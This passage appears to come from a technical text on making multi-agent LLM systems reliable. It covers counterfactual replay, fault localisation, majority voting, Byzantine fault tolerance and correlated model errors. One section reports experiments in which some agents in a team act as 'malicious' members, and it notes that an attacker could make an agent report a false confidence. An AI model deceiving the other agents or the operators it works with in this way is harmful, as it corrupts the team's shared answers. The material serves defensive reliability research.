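A run can pass for the wrong reason. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. None of the whole-task methods obtained the weather records. The plain rerun still produced the accepted answer, 30%, but its output stated that this was based on general historical patterns. The benchmark counts this as a repair, although the original problem remained.

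In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) directly compared corrected replays with no-op replays. They had a model mark local errors that didn't seem to decide the outcome by themselves. They replayed the run from each marked error twice, once with the original step and once with a corrected one. They did this in seven settings, each with 50 failed and 50 successful runs. The table gives the share of failed runs that succeeded on replay, averaged over the marked errors in each run.

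| System and tasks | No-op replay | With correction | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions (MMLU) | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| MathChat, exam questions (MMLU) | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| ChatDev, exam questions (MMLU) | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
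| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

Corrections clearly helped in four of the seven settings. In those four, many errors marked as harmless were apparently decisive, since correcting just one of them made the run succeed. The corrections came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, while many agents ran on the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B. On exam questions, a stronger model's correction might supply the answer, so part of the effect may come from its knowledge and not from repairing the right step.

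Ma and colleagues also tested DoVer with a MathChat team on GSMPlus, where its edits succeeded 49% of the time. In MASIF, replays with no change succeeded 42% of the time on those problems, so much of DoVer's success on GSMPlus could be due to chance. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of DoVer's edits, because the experiments used different models and different failures. DoVer's success rate of 18% to 28% on Magentic-One is more convincing, because replays of that system's GAIA failures rarely succeeded without a change.

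Successful runs can also fail on replay by chance. When Huang and colleagues replayed successful Magentic-One runs without changing anything, only 37% succeeded again. An operator who replays a successful run to check that a correction does no harm therefore also needs no-op replays of that run for comparison.

### Why the control must start at the same step

How often a no-op replay succeeds depends on where it starts. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied 62 failures of single agents that handled refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. They chose failures that seldom recovered when replayed from the first irreversible action, such as a refund. No-op replays from that action succeeded 3.5% of the time on average, compared with 27.7% from a random step in the same runs, probably because an earlier start often gives the agent more decisions to make differently.

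*ReplayRCA* uses this control to score models that diagnose failures. Each model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The original agent then continues the run five times from the replacement and five times from its own action at the same step. The score is the difference in success rates. A model can't pass the agent a written plan, because the system removes free-text explanations from the replacement action and shortens other text.

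In one failed run, the agent had compensated a customer for late deliveries, but the required email was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 models proposed a better email at step 43, and all five replays of each proposal succeeded, compared with one of five no-op replays, which made no correction. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its replays succeeded, but three of the five no-op replays from that step did, so the change may have made things worse, which its failed replays alone would not have shown.

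Across all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51 points, though its lead over the other models could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the other models about the faulty step most often, choosing the step they most often blamed in 87% of the failures, but it ranked eighth at repairing the runs. A benchmark that scores agreement with a label may therefore not identify the model with the most useful diagnoses.

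### How many replays are enough

Suppose the sales brief succeeds in 40% of no-op replays and 80% of replays with the searcher's figure corrected. The correction raises the success rate by 40 percentage points, and half of the successes in the corrected group would probably have happened without it. The failure rate falls from 60% to 20%, so the correction prevents two-thirds of the failures.

But the operator has to estimate these true rates from a limited number of replays. The table shows how often a difference this large, in either direction, would appear by chance if the correction did nothing. The figures come from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

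| Replays in each group | Successes without and with correction | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 and 4 | 52% |
| 10 | 4 and 8 | 17% |
| 20 | 8 and 16 | 2% |

Five replays in each group say almost nothing here, and ten are still weak evidence. Twenty would be convincing if the results matched the true rates exactly, but they could easily come out closer together. A common formula gives the number of replays per group, n, needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level:

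n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the success rate without the correction and p₁ is the rate with it. For rates of 0.4 and 0.8, n is about 20, and a standard adjustment for small samples raises it to about 28, so the operator should plan for roughly 30 replays of each kind. Smaller effects require far more replays. Detecting an improvement from 40% to 50% takes about 385 per group. Failures that almost never recover without the correction need far fewer. If no-op replays succeed zero times out of five and corrected ones succeed four times out of five, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance is just under 5%.

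Experiments like *MASIF* and *ReplayRCA* can use few replays per failure because they average over many failures. The average is precise enough to judge a method, but an operator investigating a single failure needs a precise result for that failure, which averaging doesn't provide. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures in *ReplayRCA* twice, its average score changed by 3.5 points, but its score on a single failure changed by 21 points on average.

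Before starting, the operator should also decide how many replays to run and what counts as success. Otherwise, they may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), which studies a language model that plays games, writes down these rules before each round and then runs ten continuations with a fix and ten without.

Testing many suspects also raises the risk of blaming a harmless step. If ten harmless steps each have a 5% chance of looking decisive, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. A sensible approach is to test several suspects with a few replays each, then retest the most promising one with new replays. A judge's reading of the trace is useful even if it is often wrong, because it shortens the list of suspects.

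### When several steps appear to matter

An operator may suspect several steps but have no good correction to try. One option is to return to each step, let the agent choose its action again, and see how often the run then succeeds. But Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that repeating one step also repeats every later step, so a harmless early step can appear to matter.

In an invented version of the sales run, the searcher reads the page correctly 60% of the time. Replaying from the planner's step succeeds 60% of the time, even though the plan was fine, because the searcher also runs again. Replaying from the searcher's step has the same success rate. Replaying from the analyst's step never helps, because its input already contains the wrong figure.

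Shah chooses the latest step whose repetition clearly improves the outcome, which here is the searcher's. After that step, the run is bound to fail. The rule needs enough replays at every step, since a missed effect makes it pick a step that is too early and a false alarm makes it pick one that is too late. It also works only for mistakes that the agent would sometimes avoid. If the searcher misread the page every time, repeating its step would show no effect, though correcting it would still repair the run.

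For mistakes that cause a failure only in combination, Shah estimates Shapley values by repeating different sets of steps. In a synthetic run that fails only if two steps both go wrong, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the equal split that theory predicts. Shah tested both methods on synthetic runs with known causes, so their accuracy on real agent teams is still unknown.

### Comparing many runs without correcting anything

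Repeated runs can also provide clues when the operator has no correction to test and cannot restart from the middle of a run. Software engineers have long used spectrum-based fault localisation, which compares the parts of a program that run in failed tests with those that run in successful ones. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts this technique to agent teams. Its method, FAMAS, reruns a failed task 20 times from the start. A language model then groups similar steps, so that two differently worded searches with the same result count as one action.

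FAMAS calculates a suspicion score S for each action in the original failed run:

K = ½ × [F / (F + F₀) + F / (F + P)]

S = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

F is the number of failed runs that contain the action, F₀ is the number of failed runs without it, and P is the number of successful runs that contain it. K is therefore high if the action appears in most failures and few successes. If an action occurs f times in a run, that run adds λ^(f − 1) to F or P instead of 1, with λ set to 0.9.

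The other factors are adjustments for agent teams. β is the action's share of everything its agent did, and γ is the share of that agent's runs in which the action appeared. α gives extra weight to actions that the original failed run repeated f times:

α = 1 + log(f) / log(1/λ)

Suppose 12 of 21 sales runs fail. The searcher takes the first figure on the page in 11 failed runs and 2 successful ones, so K for that action is 0.88. The planner writes a plan in all 21 runs, so K for that action is 0.79. The base score correctly ranks the searcher's action first.

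The adjustments can reverse this. If the planner only ever writes the plan, β and γ are both 1 and its final score is 3.1. If the searcher takes three actions in each run, its score is 1.7. β and γ raise the scores of actions an agent takes routinely, whether or not they are related to failure. α has an even larger effect, since an action that occurs twice in the failed run gets 7.6 times the weight of one that occurs once.

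On Who&When, the adjustments helped overall. FAMAS ranked the right action first in 54 of the 184 failures, compared with 39 for K alone without its penalty for repetition. Removing either β or γ lowered the number of correct answers by three, while removing the parts that deal with repetition lowered it by 11.

| Who&When runs | Right agent | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 55.6% | 23.8% |
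| Long | 62.1% | 41.4% |
| All | 57.6% | 29.35% |

On the short runs, FAMAS does slightly worse than always naming the second step, but on the long runs it does far better than the position rules or the original GPT-4o judges. Long runs contain more repeated actions, which FAMAS can use. Grouping similar steps may also make the task easier, because naming one group can cover several steps in the log. Ge and colleagues chose a value of λ that worked well on these same failures, so its results on new failures might be slightly worse.

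FAMAS took an average of 105 minutes per failure, from 38 for short runs to 248 for long ones. With five reruns instead of 20, it still found the right action in 46 failures on average, so the first few reruns provide most of the benefit.

The method has trouble when the team never completes a task, because P is then zero for every action. K then depends only on how common an action is among the failures, so routine actions can score as high as the real cause. Successful runs can also mislead the method, because a mistake that the team later repaired looks less likely to cause failure. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second problem in a later method for improving agents' written instructions. A language model checks whether an action in a successful run introduced an error, and the method counts any action that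 did as evidence of failure. Together with other changes, this raised success on a set of software tasks from 75% to 92%, compared with 89% for the best alternative method.

These scores still measure association. If the searcher always opens a certain website before misreading a figure, opening the site will look as suspicious as the misreading. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes comparing runs, which shows which causes are plausible, from rerunning with a changed step, which tests one of them directly. The operator could use FAMAS to pick two or three suspects and replay the run with each one corrected. Correcting the figure would repair the brief, while choosing a different website would help only if the searcher read the new page correctly.

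## Voting among redundant agents

Attribution and replay help an operator repair a system after a run fails, while redundancy can prevent one agent's mistake from causing a failure. In the most common arrangement, several agents do the same job separately, and a voter outputs the majority answer.

### The majority formula

Suppose three searchers look up the company's 2025 sales. Each has a probability p of finding the right figure, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority is therefore right with probability

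R = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.90, R is 0.972, so the number of wrong figures in 1,000 requests falls from 100 to 28. The success rate of the four-agent pipeline rises from 0.83 to 0.90.

Engineers call this a 2-out-of-3 system. A k-out-of-n system works as long as at least k of its n parts work, and its reliability is

R = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parts out of n. With searchers at 0.90, a majority of five is right 99.1% of the time and a majority of seven 99.7%.

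The voter can detect some of the remaining failures. If two of the three searchers return different wrong figures, it receives three different answers and can report that there is no majority. The user gets a wrong figure only when the wrong searchers agree. This is more likely than it would be if their errors were independent, because agents can inherit the same faulty search result, as Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*. Even a large margin may therefore reflect a single mistake.

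### When voting makes matters worse

Subtracting p from the formula for three voters shows how much the vote changes:

R − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

When p is below one half, the last factor is negative and voting lowers reliability. If searchers are each right 40% of the time, a majority vote is right only 35% of the time with three of them and 27% with nine.

The threshold of one half assumes that every wrong searcher gives the same wrong answer. If the wrong answers differ, the right one can win with less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time but makes many different mistakes, so the right answer is still the most common. Voting favors the right answer when it is more likely than any single wrong one. The sales example is a bad case for voting because the misleading page leads with one figure, $48 million, and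 searchers that misread the page will probably all report it.

An agent can also be above the threshold on average but below it on many tasks. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions and compared a single answer with a majority vote over 64 answers from the same model. Voting raised average accuracy from 34% to 37% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27% to 31% for Llama-3-8B. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. The averages still rose because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the many smaller losses.

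High agreement did not reliably mean a correct answer. Among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. These models are small and the questions were hard for them, so a stronger model should fall below the threshold less often. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) likewise reports that voting helps on easy questions and does nothing or causes harm on hard ones. An operator should therefore estimate p separately for each kind of task before adding voters. Operators could also judge the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes, so that a correct minority can win.

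### Standby spares

A standby spare does nothing until the first agent fails, then takes over. This uses much less compute than voting, but something has to detect the failure.

Suppose a detector catches a share d of the wrong outputs and wrongly rejects a share a of the right ones. The system then uses the spare's answer without checking it. If the two agents are equally good and fail independently, the reliability is

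R = p + p(1 − p)(d − a)

A perfect detector would raise the searcher's success rate from 0.90 to 0.99. Comparing this formula with the one for three voters shows that a spare does better than the vote when d − a is greater than 2p − 1, which is 0.8 for the searcher. The combination of warning signals described earlier caught 63% of failures and flagged 10% of successes, so its d − a is only 0.53. With that detector, the searcher and its spare would reach 0.948.

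A failed part is easy to detect when it stops responding, because a time limit is enough to trigger the spare. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) notes that engineers often cut costs by assuming that a computer may fail to respond "but will never respond incorrectly". Agents frequently break this assumption. The searcher's half-year figure, for example, is wrong but arrives on time and in the right format.

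Some tasks have a good detector, such as a set of tests for a program. One right answer among n agents is then enough, because the tests can identify it, so the reliability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Three agents at 0.90 would reach 0.999, compared with 0.972 for a vote.

### Voting at every step

In a long task, voting at every step can be much more reliable than voting once at the end. The earlier chain of 100 steps, each with a reliability of 0.99, succeeds 37% of the time. If three teams each do the whole task and then vote, at least two of them are right only 30% of the time. If three agents vote at every step instead, each step has a reliability of 0.9997 and the chain succeeds 97% of the time. Both arrangements use 300 agent calls.

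Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea to an extreme with a system called MAKER. It gives each agent a single step, with only the information needed for that step. It keeps asking new agents until one answer has k more votes than any other. In the worst case, where all wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins a step with probability

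P = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer k ahead, swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead and is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely. This ratio depends only on the final lead, so a score of 10 to 7 is as convincing as 3 to 0.

A task of s steps succeeds with probability Pˢ. To reach a target probability t, k must be at least

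ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

rounded up to a whole number. Suppose each agent is right 99.9% of the time and the task has about a million steps. Without voting, success is practically impossible. A required lead of two gives a 35% chance of finishing without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. A billion steps would need a lead of four, because k grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

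Small steps also make votes easier to compare. If each agent handled many steps, two agents' votes would count as the same only if their whole sequences of actions matched exactly, and long sequences rarely match. If agents get each step right 99% of the time, Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that giving each agent 100 steps instead of one roughly doubles the cost of a million-step task, while giving each agent 500 steps instead of one multiplies it by more than 100.

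### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, reports in its summary *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that reasoning models of the time, such as Claude 3.7, had failed completely beyond about eight disks.

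Each MAKER agent received the previous move, the current position and a rule for choosing the next move. It returned its move and the resulting position. The agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. An answer needed a three-vote lead to win. MAKER finished the puzzle without error.

Before votes were counted, a program also discarded any response that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and asked for a new one. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of repairing them reduced the number of steps on which the first two agents were both wrong.

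One step still took 18 votes. Many agents mistook the bottom disk of the same stack for the top one and chose the same illegal move. They wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so MAKER split their votes between two answers, which probably helped the correct answer win.

A single successful run is weak evidence of how often MAKER would succeed. Better evidence is that the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round of votes, as the theory predicts. The bigger limitation is that the agents had a correct strategy from the start, and every step had one right answer that a program could compare exactly. In a preliminary test with fewer of these advantages, agents also voted on how to break multiplication problems into parts. They solved every five-digit problem and 95% of six-digit ones.

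### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies step-by-step voting to business tasks such as checking invoices, routing customer requests and analysing contracts. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

1. A planner divides the task into small actions and records which ones depend on others.
2. Five agents do each action in parallel, on different models such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash.
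3. A program turns each output into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and groups outputs with similar vectors.
4. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise, the system adds four agents at a time, up to 13.
5. The chosen answer goes to the actions that depend on it.

Patel and colleagues present the following figures as results, but they have different origins.

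| Figure | Origin |
|---|---|
| Five agents reduce errors from 5% to 0.11% | Majority formula, assuming independence |
| Up to 13 agents reduce errors to 3.4 per million | Attributed to the same formula, which gives 1.0 |
| Errors correlate at 0.42 at first, 0.18 with varied temperature and 0.08 across model families | Reported as observed |
| Close votes in 11% of actions | Reported as observed |
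| Five agents take 47% longer than one | Reported as observed |
| Costs fall by 80% | Unclear; five calls at a fifth of the price would cost the same as one |

Patel and colleagues therefore calculated the headline reliability rather than measuring it. Measuring a defect rate of 3.4 per million would take millions of actions with known answers. They explain in an appendix that their defect figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which is the k-out-of-n formula above.

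The calculation also assumes that 13 agents vote on every action, but the system starts with five. A wrong answer with three of the five votes has exactly 60%, which is enough to pass. If wrong agents always agree, as the formula assumes, either the right or the wrong answer always gets at least three votes, so the system never adds agents and the error rate stays at about 1,160 per million. In the worked examples, however, the system adds agents after 3–2 splits and once after a 4–1 split, so it may use a stricter rule than the published one.

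The reported observations also cast doubt on the assumptions. If the agents were independent and each right 95% of the time, only about 2% of votes should split 3–2, but 11% were close. Some actions were probably much harder than others, or the program put equivalent answers into different groups. Patel and colleagues' formula for correlated errors, with their correlation of 0.08 between model families, gives about 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the headline rate. That would still be a large improvement on 50,000 for a single agent, and the design is sensible.

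### Members that may lie

With a trusted voter, 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f wrong answers, because the other f + 1 agents are right and form a majority. This holds even if the wrong agents are malicious and coordinate their answers, because each agent has only one vote and the voter receives every vote.

The problem is harder if no trusted voter exists and the members have to agree among themselves, because a faulty member can send different messages to different members. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault. The name comes from a paper by Lamport and colleagues in which generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. Agreement requires that all honest members settle on the same value and that, if the sender is honest, they settle on the value it sent. Lamport and colleagues prove that tolerating f faulty members requires at least 3f + 1 members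 in total.

Their argument starts with three members, here a searcher and two analysts, A and B, one of which may be faulty. The searcher sends both analysts a sales figure, and the analysts tell each other what they received. Suppose A receives $100 million from the searcher, but B reports having received $48 million. There are two possible explanations:

- The searcher is honest and B is lying. A must then use $100 million.
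- The searcher sent different figures, and B is honestly reporting what it received.

A can't tell these cases apart, so it has to use $100 million in both. But in the second case, B has to use $48 million for the same reason. The two honest analysts then disagree, so no procedure works for three members. The proof extends this result to larger groups by having each of the three simulate up to f members.

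Adding a fourth member lets the group tolerate one liar. The searcher sends the figure to three analysts. Each analyst passes on what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of its three figures. If one analyst lies, the honest ones still have two copies of the searcher's figure. If the searcher lies, all three analysts are honest and end up with the same three figures, so they choose the same majority figure, or the same default value if there is no majority.

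This protection requires many messages. Tolerating f faults takes f + 1 rounds, and the last round alone takes six messages for four members and one fault, or 120 for seven members and two faults. Unforgeable signatures remove the 3f + 1 requirement because B can no longer invent a figure and attribute it to the searcher.

Most agent teams can use ordinary software to deliver the same copy of each message to every agent and count the votes. No agent can then tell different members different things, so 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f faulty ones. The agents can still agree on a wrong figure, which is why Lamport and colleagues recommend separate sources for important inputs.

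### Right answers with six of seven members malicious

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that teams of seven agents, six of them malicious, answered 70% to 90% of the maths questions correctly. The teams exchanged answers through several network layouts. By the classical bound, a group of seven can tolerate only two malicious members.

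The "malicious" agents in this test ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4o-mini behind the one normal agent. They received the same instructions as the normal agent and were not trying to deceive anyone. Each task had only ten questions, chosen because the stronger model usually got them right and the weaker one often didn't. Even so, 63% to 71% of the agents' first answers to the maths questions were right. The normal agent can account for at most 14 percentage points of that, so the weaker agents must have been right more than half the time.

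In a second, tougher experiment, six agents running Llama 3 started with wrong answers and one running Llama 3.1 started with the right one. The group still reached the right answer on all ten questions in every layout by following the most confident agent. A classifier trained on right and wrong answers estimated each agent's confidence from its internal activations, so the confidence scores were fairly good at detecting wrong answers. But a real attacker who controlled an agent could report any confidence for it.

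These results don't refute the bound, because the agents were solving a different problem. An agent can check a maths answer by working it out again, so one correct argument can outweigh six wrong votes. It can't work out what the searcher told another analyst. The bound applies to agreement on information of that kind, and it covers everything a faulty member might do. Withstanding one weak form of attack is no counterexample. (With only one honest member, agreement among the honest members is also trivial.)

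In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) describe an experiment in which 15 honest agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Before each round, a program removed the highest and lowest proposals, as many from each end as there were malicious agents. The group almost always reached agreement, even with more malicious agents than the bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that their attackers pushed towards the extremes, which the program removed, and that a cleverer attacker could propose less extreme values.

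Without the program, the agents often failed to agree even when the bound was satisfied. With two malicious agents at the standard temperature, they agreed in one of ten runs, compared with all ten when the program was used. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found similar trouble with no malicious agents. Groups of four to 16 agents had to settle on one of their starting numbers, and no agent had a reason to prefer any of them. Only 41.6% of the runs succeeded, and most of the others ran out of time. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67% of its runs and the smaller in 16%, but both were small models. For now, it seems wise to let a program combine the agents' answers instead of asking the agents to negotiate.

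### Comparing free-form answers

A program can easily compare two numbers or two moves in a puzzle, but two correct paragraphs about company sales will almost never match word for word. Grouping texts by similarity, as the Six Sigma Agent does, handles differences such as "$5M" and "$5,000,000". But it may also group "sales rose 25%" with "sales fell 25%", because they differ by only one word.

A safer method is to vote on the parts of the answer that have a fixed form. The three searchers could each return an amount, a currency, a period and a source, and one writer could turn the winning values into prose. For numbers, the voter can take the median, one of the two methods Lamport and colleagues suggest for combining values. If the searchers report $100 million, $100.2 million and $48 million, the median is $100 million, even though no two figures match.

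Voting on an action must take place before the action is carried out. If three agents each issue a refund and the voter then compares the results, the customer has already received three refunds. The agents should propose the refund, and the system should carry out the winning proposal once.

### The voter as a weak point

If the voter fails, the whole group fails, so the system's reliability is the searchers' combined reliability multiplied by the voter's reliability, v. For three searchers at 0.90 each, this is 0.972 × v. If v is below about 0.926, the system is less reliable than a single searcher.

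A short program that counts matching values will rarely cause a failure, but a language model acting as the voter could. The first experiment by Zheng, Chen and colleagues included a star layout, in which all messages passed through a central agent. On questions about whether a request was safe to answer, the group was right 90% of the time with the stronger agent in the centre and 10% with a weaker one. With only ten questions, the exact figures mean little, but the difference is large. On the maths questions, putting the weaker agent in the centre lowered accuracy only from 90% to 80%.

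### What redundancy costs

Voting multiplies the number of model calls, but a flexible rule uses far fewer than a fixed one. The table applies the formulas above to a searcher with a reliability of 0.90, assuming independent mistakes and a perfect voter.

| Arrangement | Reliability | Average searcher calls |
|---|---|---|
| One searcher | 0.900 | 1 |
| Spare, with a detector that catches 63% of failures and rejects 10% of right answers | 0.948 | 1.2 |
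| Majority of three | 0.972 | 3 |
| First answer to lead by two votes | 0.988 | 2.4 |
| Spare, with a perfect detector | 0.990 | 1.1 |
| Majority of five | 0.991 | 5 |
| First answer to lead by three votes | 0.999 | 3.7 |

MAKER's rule with a lead of two is more reliable than always asking three searchers and uses fewer calls on average, because it makes extra calls only when searchers disagree. Similarly, running the third searcher in a majority of three only when the first two disagree reduces the average to 2.2 calls with no loss of reliability. In Bahuguna's experiment, a rule that stopped after eight answers if at least six agreed used 63% to 71% as many answers as always taking 64, with almost the same accuracy.

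Stopping a vote early can take longer than running all the agents at once, because later agents have to wait for the earlier votes. MAKER limits the delay by running the first three agents in parallel. Even a fully parallel vote is slower than a single call when the voter waits for the slowest agent, which is how Patel and colleagues explain their 47% delay.

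## Why redundant agents fail together

By the majority formula, three searchers that are each wrong 10% of the time produce a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time. The formula assumes that their errors are independent, which is doubtful for three copies of one agent. Every copy has the same instructions, with no rule about reporting periods, so one misleading page could cause the same error in all three.

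A common-cause failure, in which several components fail for one shared reason, can undo the benefit of redundancy. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, names the nuclear industry as the leader in studying these failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for groups of components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For agents, the equivalents would be the task, model, instructions and tools, and copies of one search agent share all four.

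### Separately written programs

N-version programming applies voting to ordinary software. Several people separately write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and a voter outputs the majority result. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently.

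Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Based on the published statistics, this would have happened about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

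About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a weak grasp of geometry rather than to the specification, which they had already revised after problems in an earlier experiment.

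But programs that share a fault do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made each one wrong on between 71 and 206 inputs. The fault made two or more programs fail on the same input only eight times.

The experiment covered one short program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Its result rules out multiplying the versions' separate failure rates to calculate how often they will fail together. Knight and Leveson do not conclude from this that N-version programming is useless.

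### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show that programs tend to fail together whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers did not copy from one another.

Imagine all the programs that people might write for one specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. A program picked at random then has an average failure rate of q = E[θ], where E is the average over all inputs. Two programs picked separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

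P(both fail) = E[θ²] = q² + Var(θ) ≥ q²

The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Agents fail independently only if this variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally difficult. Real tasks almost never meet this condition.

Suppose a quarter of the requests are hard, and each searcher is wrong on 40% of these and never on the others. Its overall failure rate is still 10%. Two searchers are both wrong on 0.25 × 0.4² = 4% of requests, compared with 1% if they failed independently. A majority of three is wrong on 8.8% of requests instead of 2.8%, and a majority of seven is still wrong on 7.2% instead of 0.3%.

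The result is worse if the hard requests are harder, because voting raises the failure rate on requests that each searcher gets wrong more than half the time. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting lowers the average failure rate if no input defeats more than half of the possible programs. Voting can still help when a few inputs violate this condition, but those inputs limit how far adding voters can lower the failure rate.

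Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they tried several invented distributions. In one of them, an average program failed on two in 10,000 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, using five versions would have brought the failure rate below one in a billion, but the uneven difficulty raised it to 17 in a billion. In another, the failure rate was lowest with seven versions and rose when they added more.

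### The beta-factor model

Nobody can list the difficulty of every request in advance, so engineers often use a cruder model with one extra number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* describes the common cause as making every component in the group fail at once. The remaining failures are independent.

For three searchers with a failure rate of q, the majority is wrong with a probability of about

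F = βq + 3[(1 − β)q]² − 2[(1 − β)q]³

The first term covers the shared failures, and the other terms apply the usual majority formula to the independent ones. If half of the failures are shared, both parts of q are 0.05, and F = 0.05 + 0.0075 − 0.00025 ≈ 0.057. The vote fails about 5.7% of the time, twice as often as it would if all failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong | Limit with many searchers |
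|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 5.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

At β = 0.5, adding two searchers prevents only about six failures per 1,000 requests. Removing the common cause would prevent far more. If the missing rule about reporting periods explains the shared failures, adding one sentence to the instructions could bring the failure rate of a majority vote among three searchers below 1%.

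The model's weakness is that it assumes a common cause makes every component fail. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, however, 551 of the 1,255 joint failures involved only two programs, and none involved more than eight of the 27. More detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, give separate probabilities for two, three or more components failing together.

The same overlap between pairs can produce different error rates in a majority vote. In the example with hard requests, two given searchers are both wrong 4% of the time, and the majority is wrong 8.8% of the time. The beta-factor model gives the same 4% with β at about 0.36, but it predicts that the majority will be wrong 4.8% of the time. The rates differ because the vote fails with probability 3 × P(a given pair fails) − 2 × P(all three fail). When all three fail together, the three pairs overlap on the same request and produce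 only one wrong answer. An operator who has requests with known answers should therefore count how often the majority is wrong rather than rely on a β estimated from pairs.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm and 349 on Hugging Face's. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have more options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

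Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two, so choosing agents from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.
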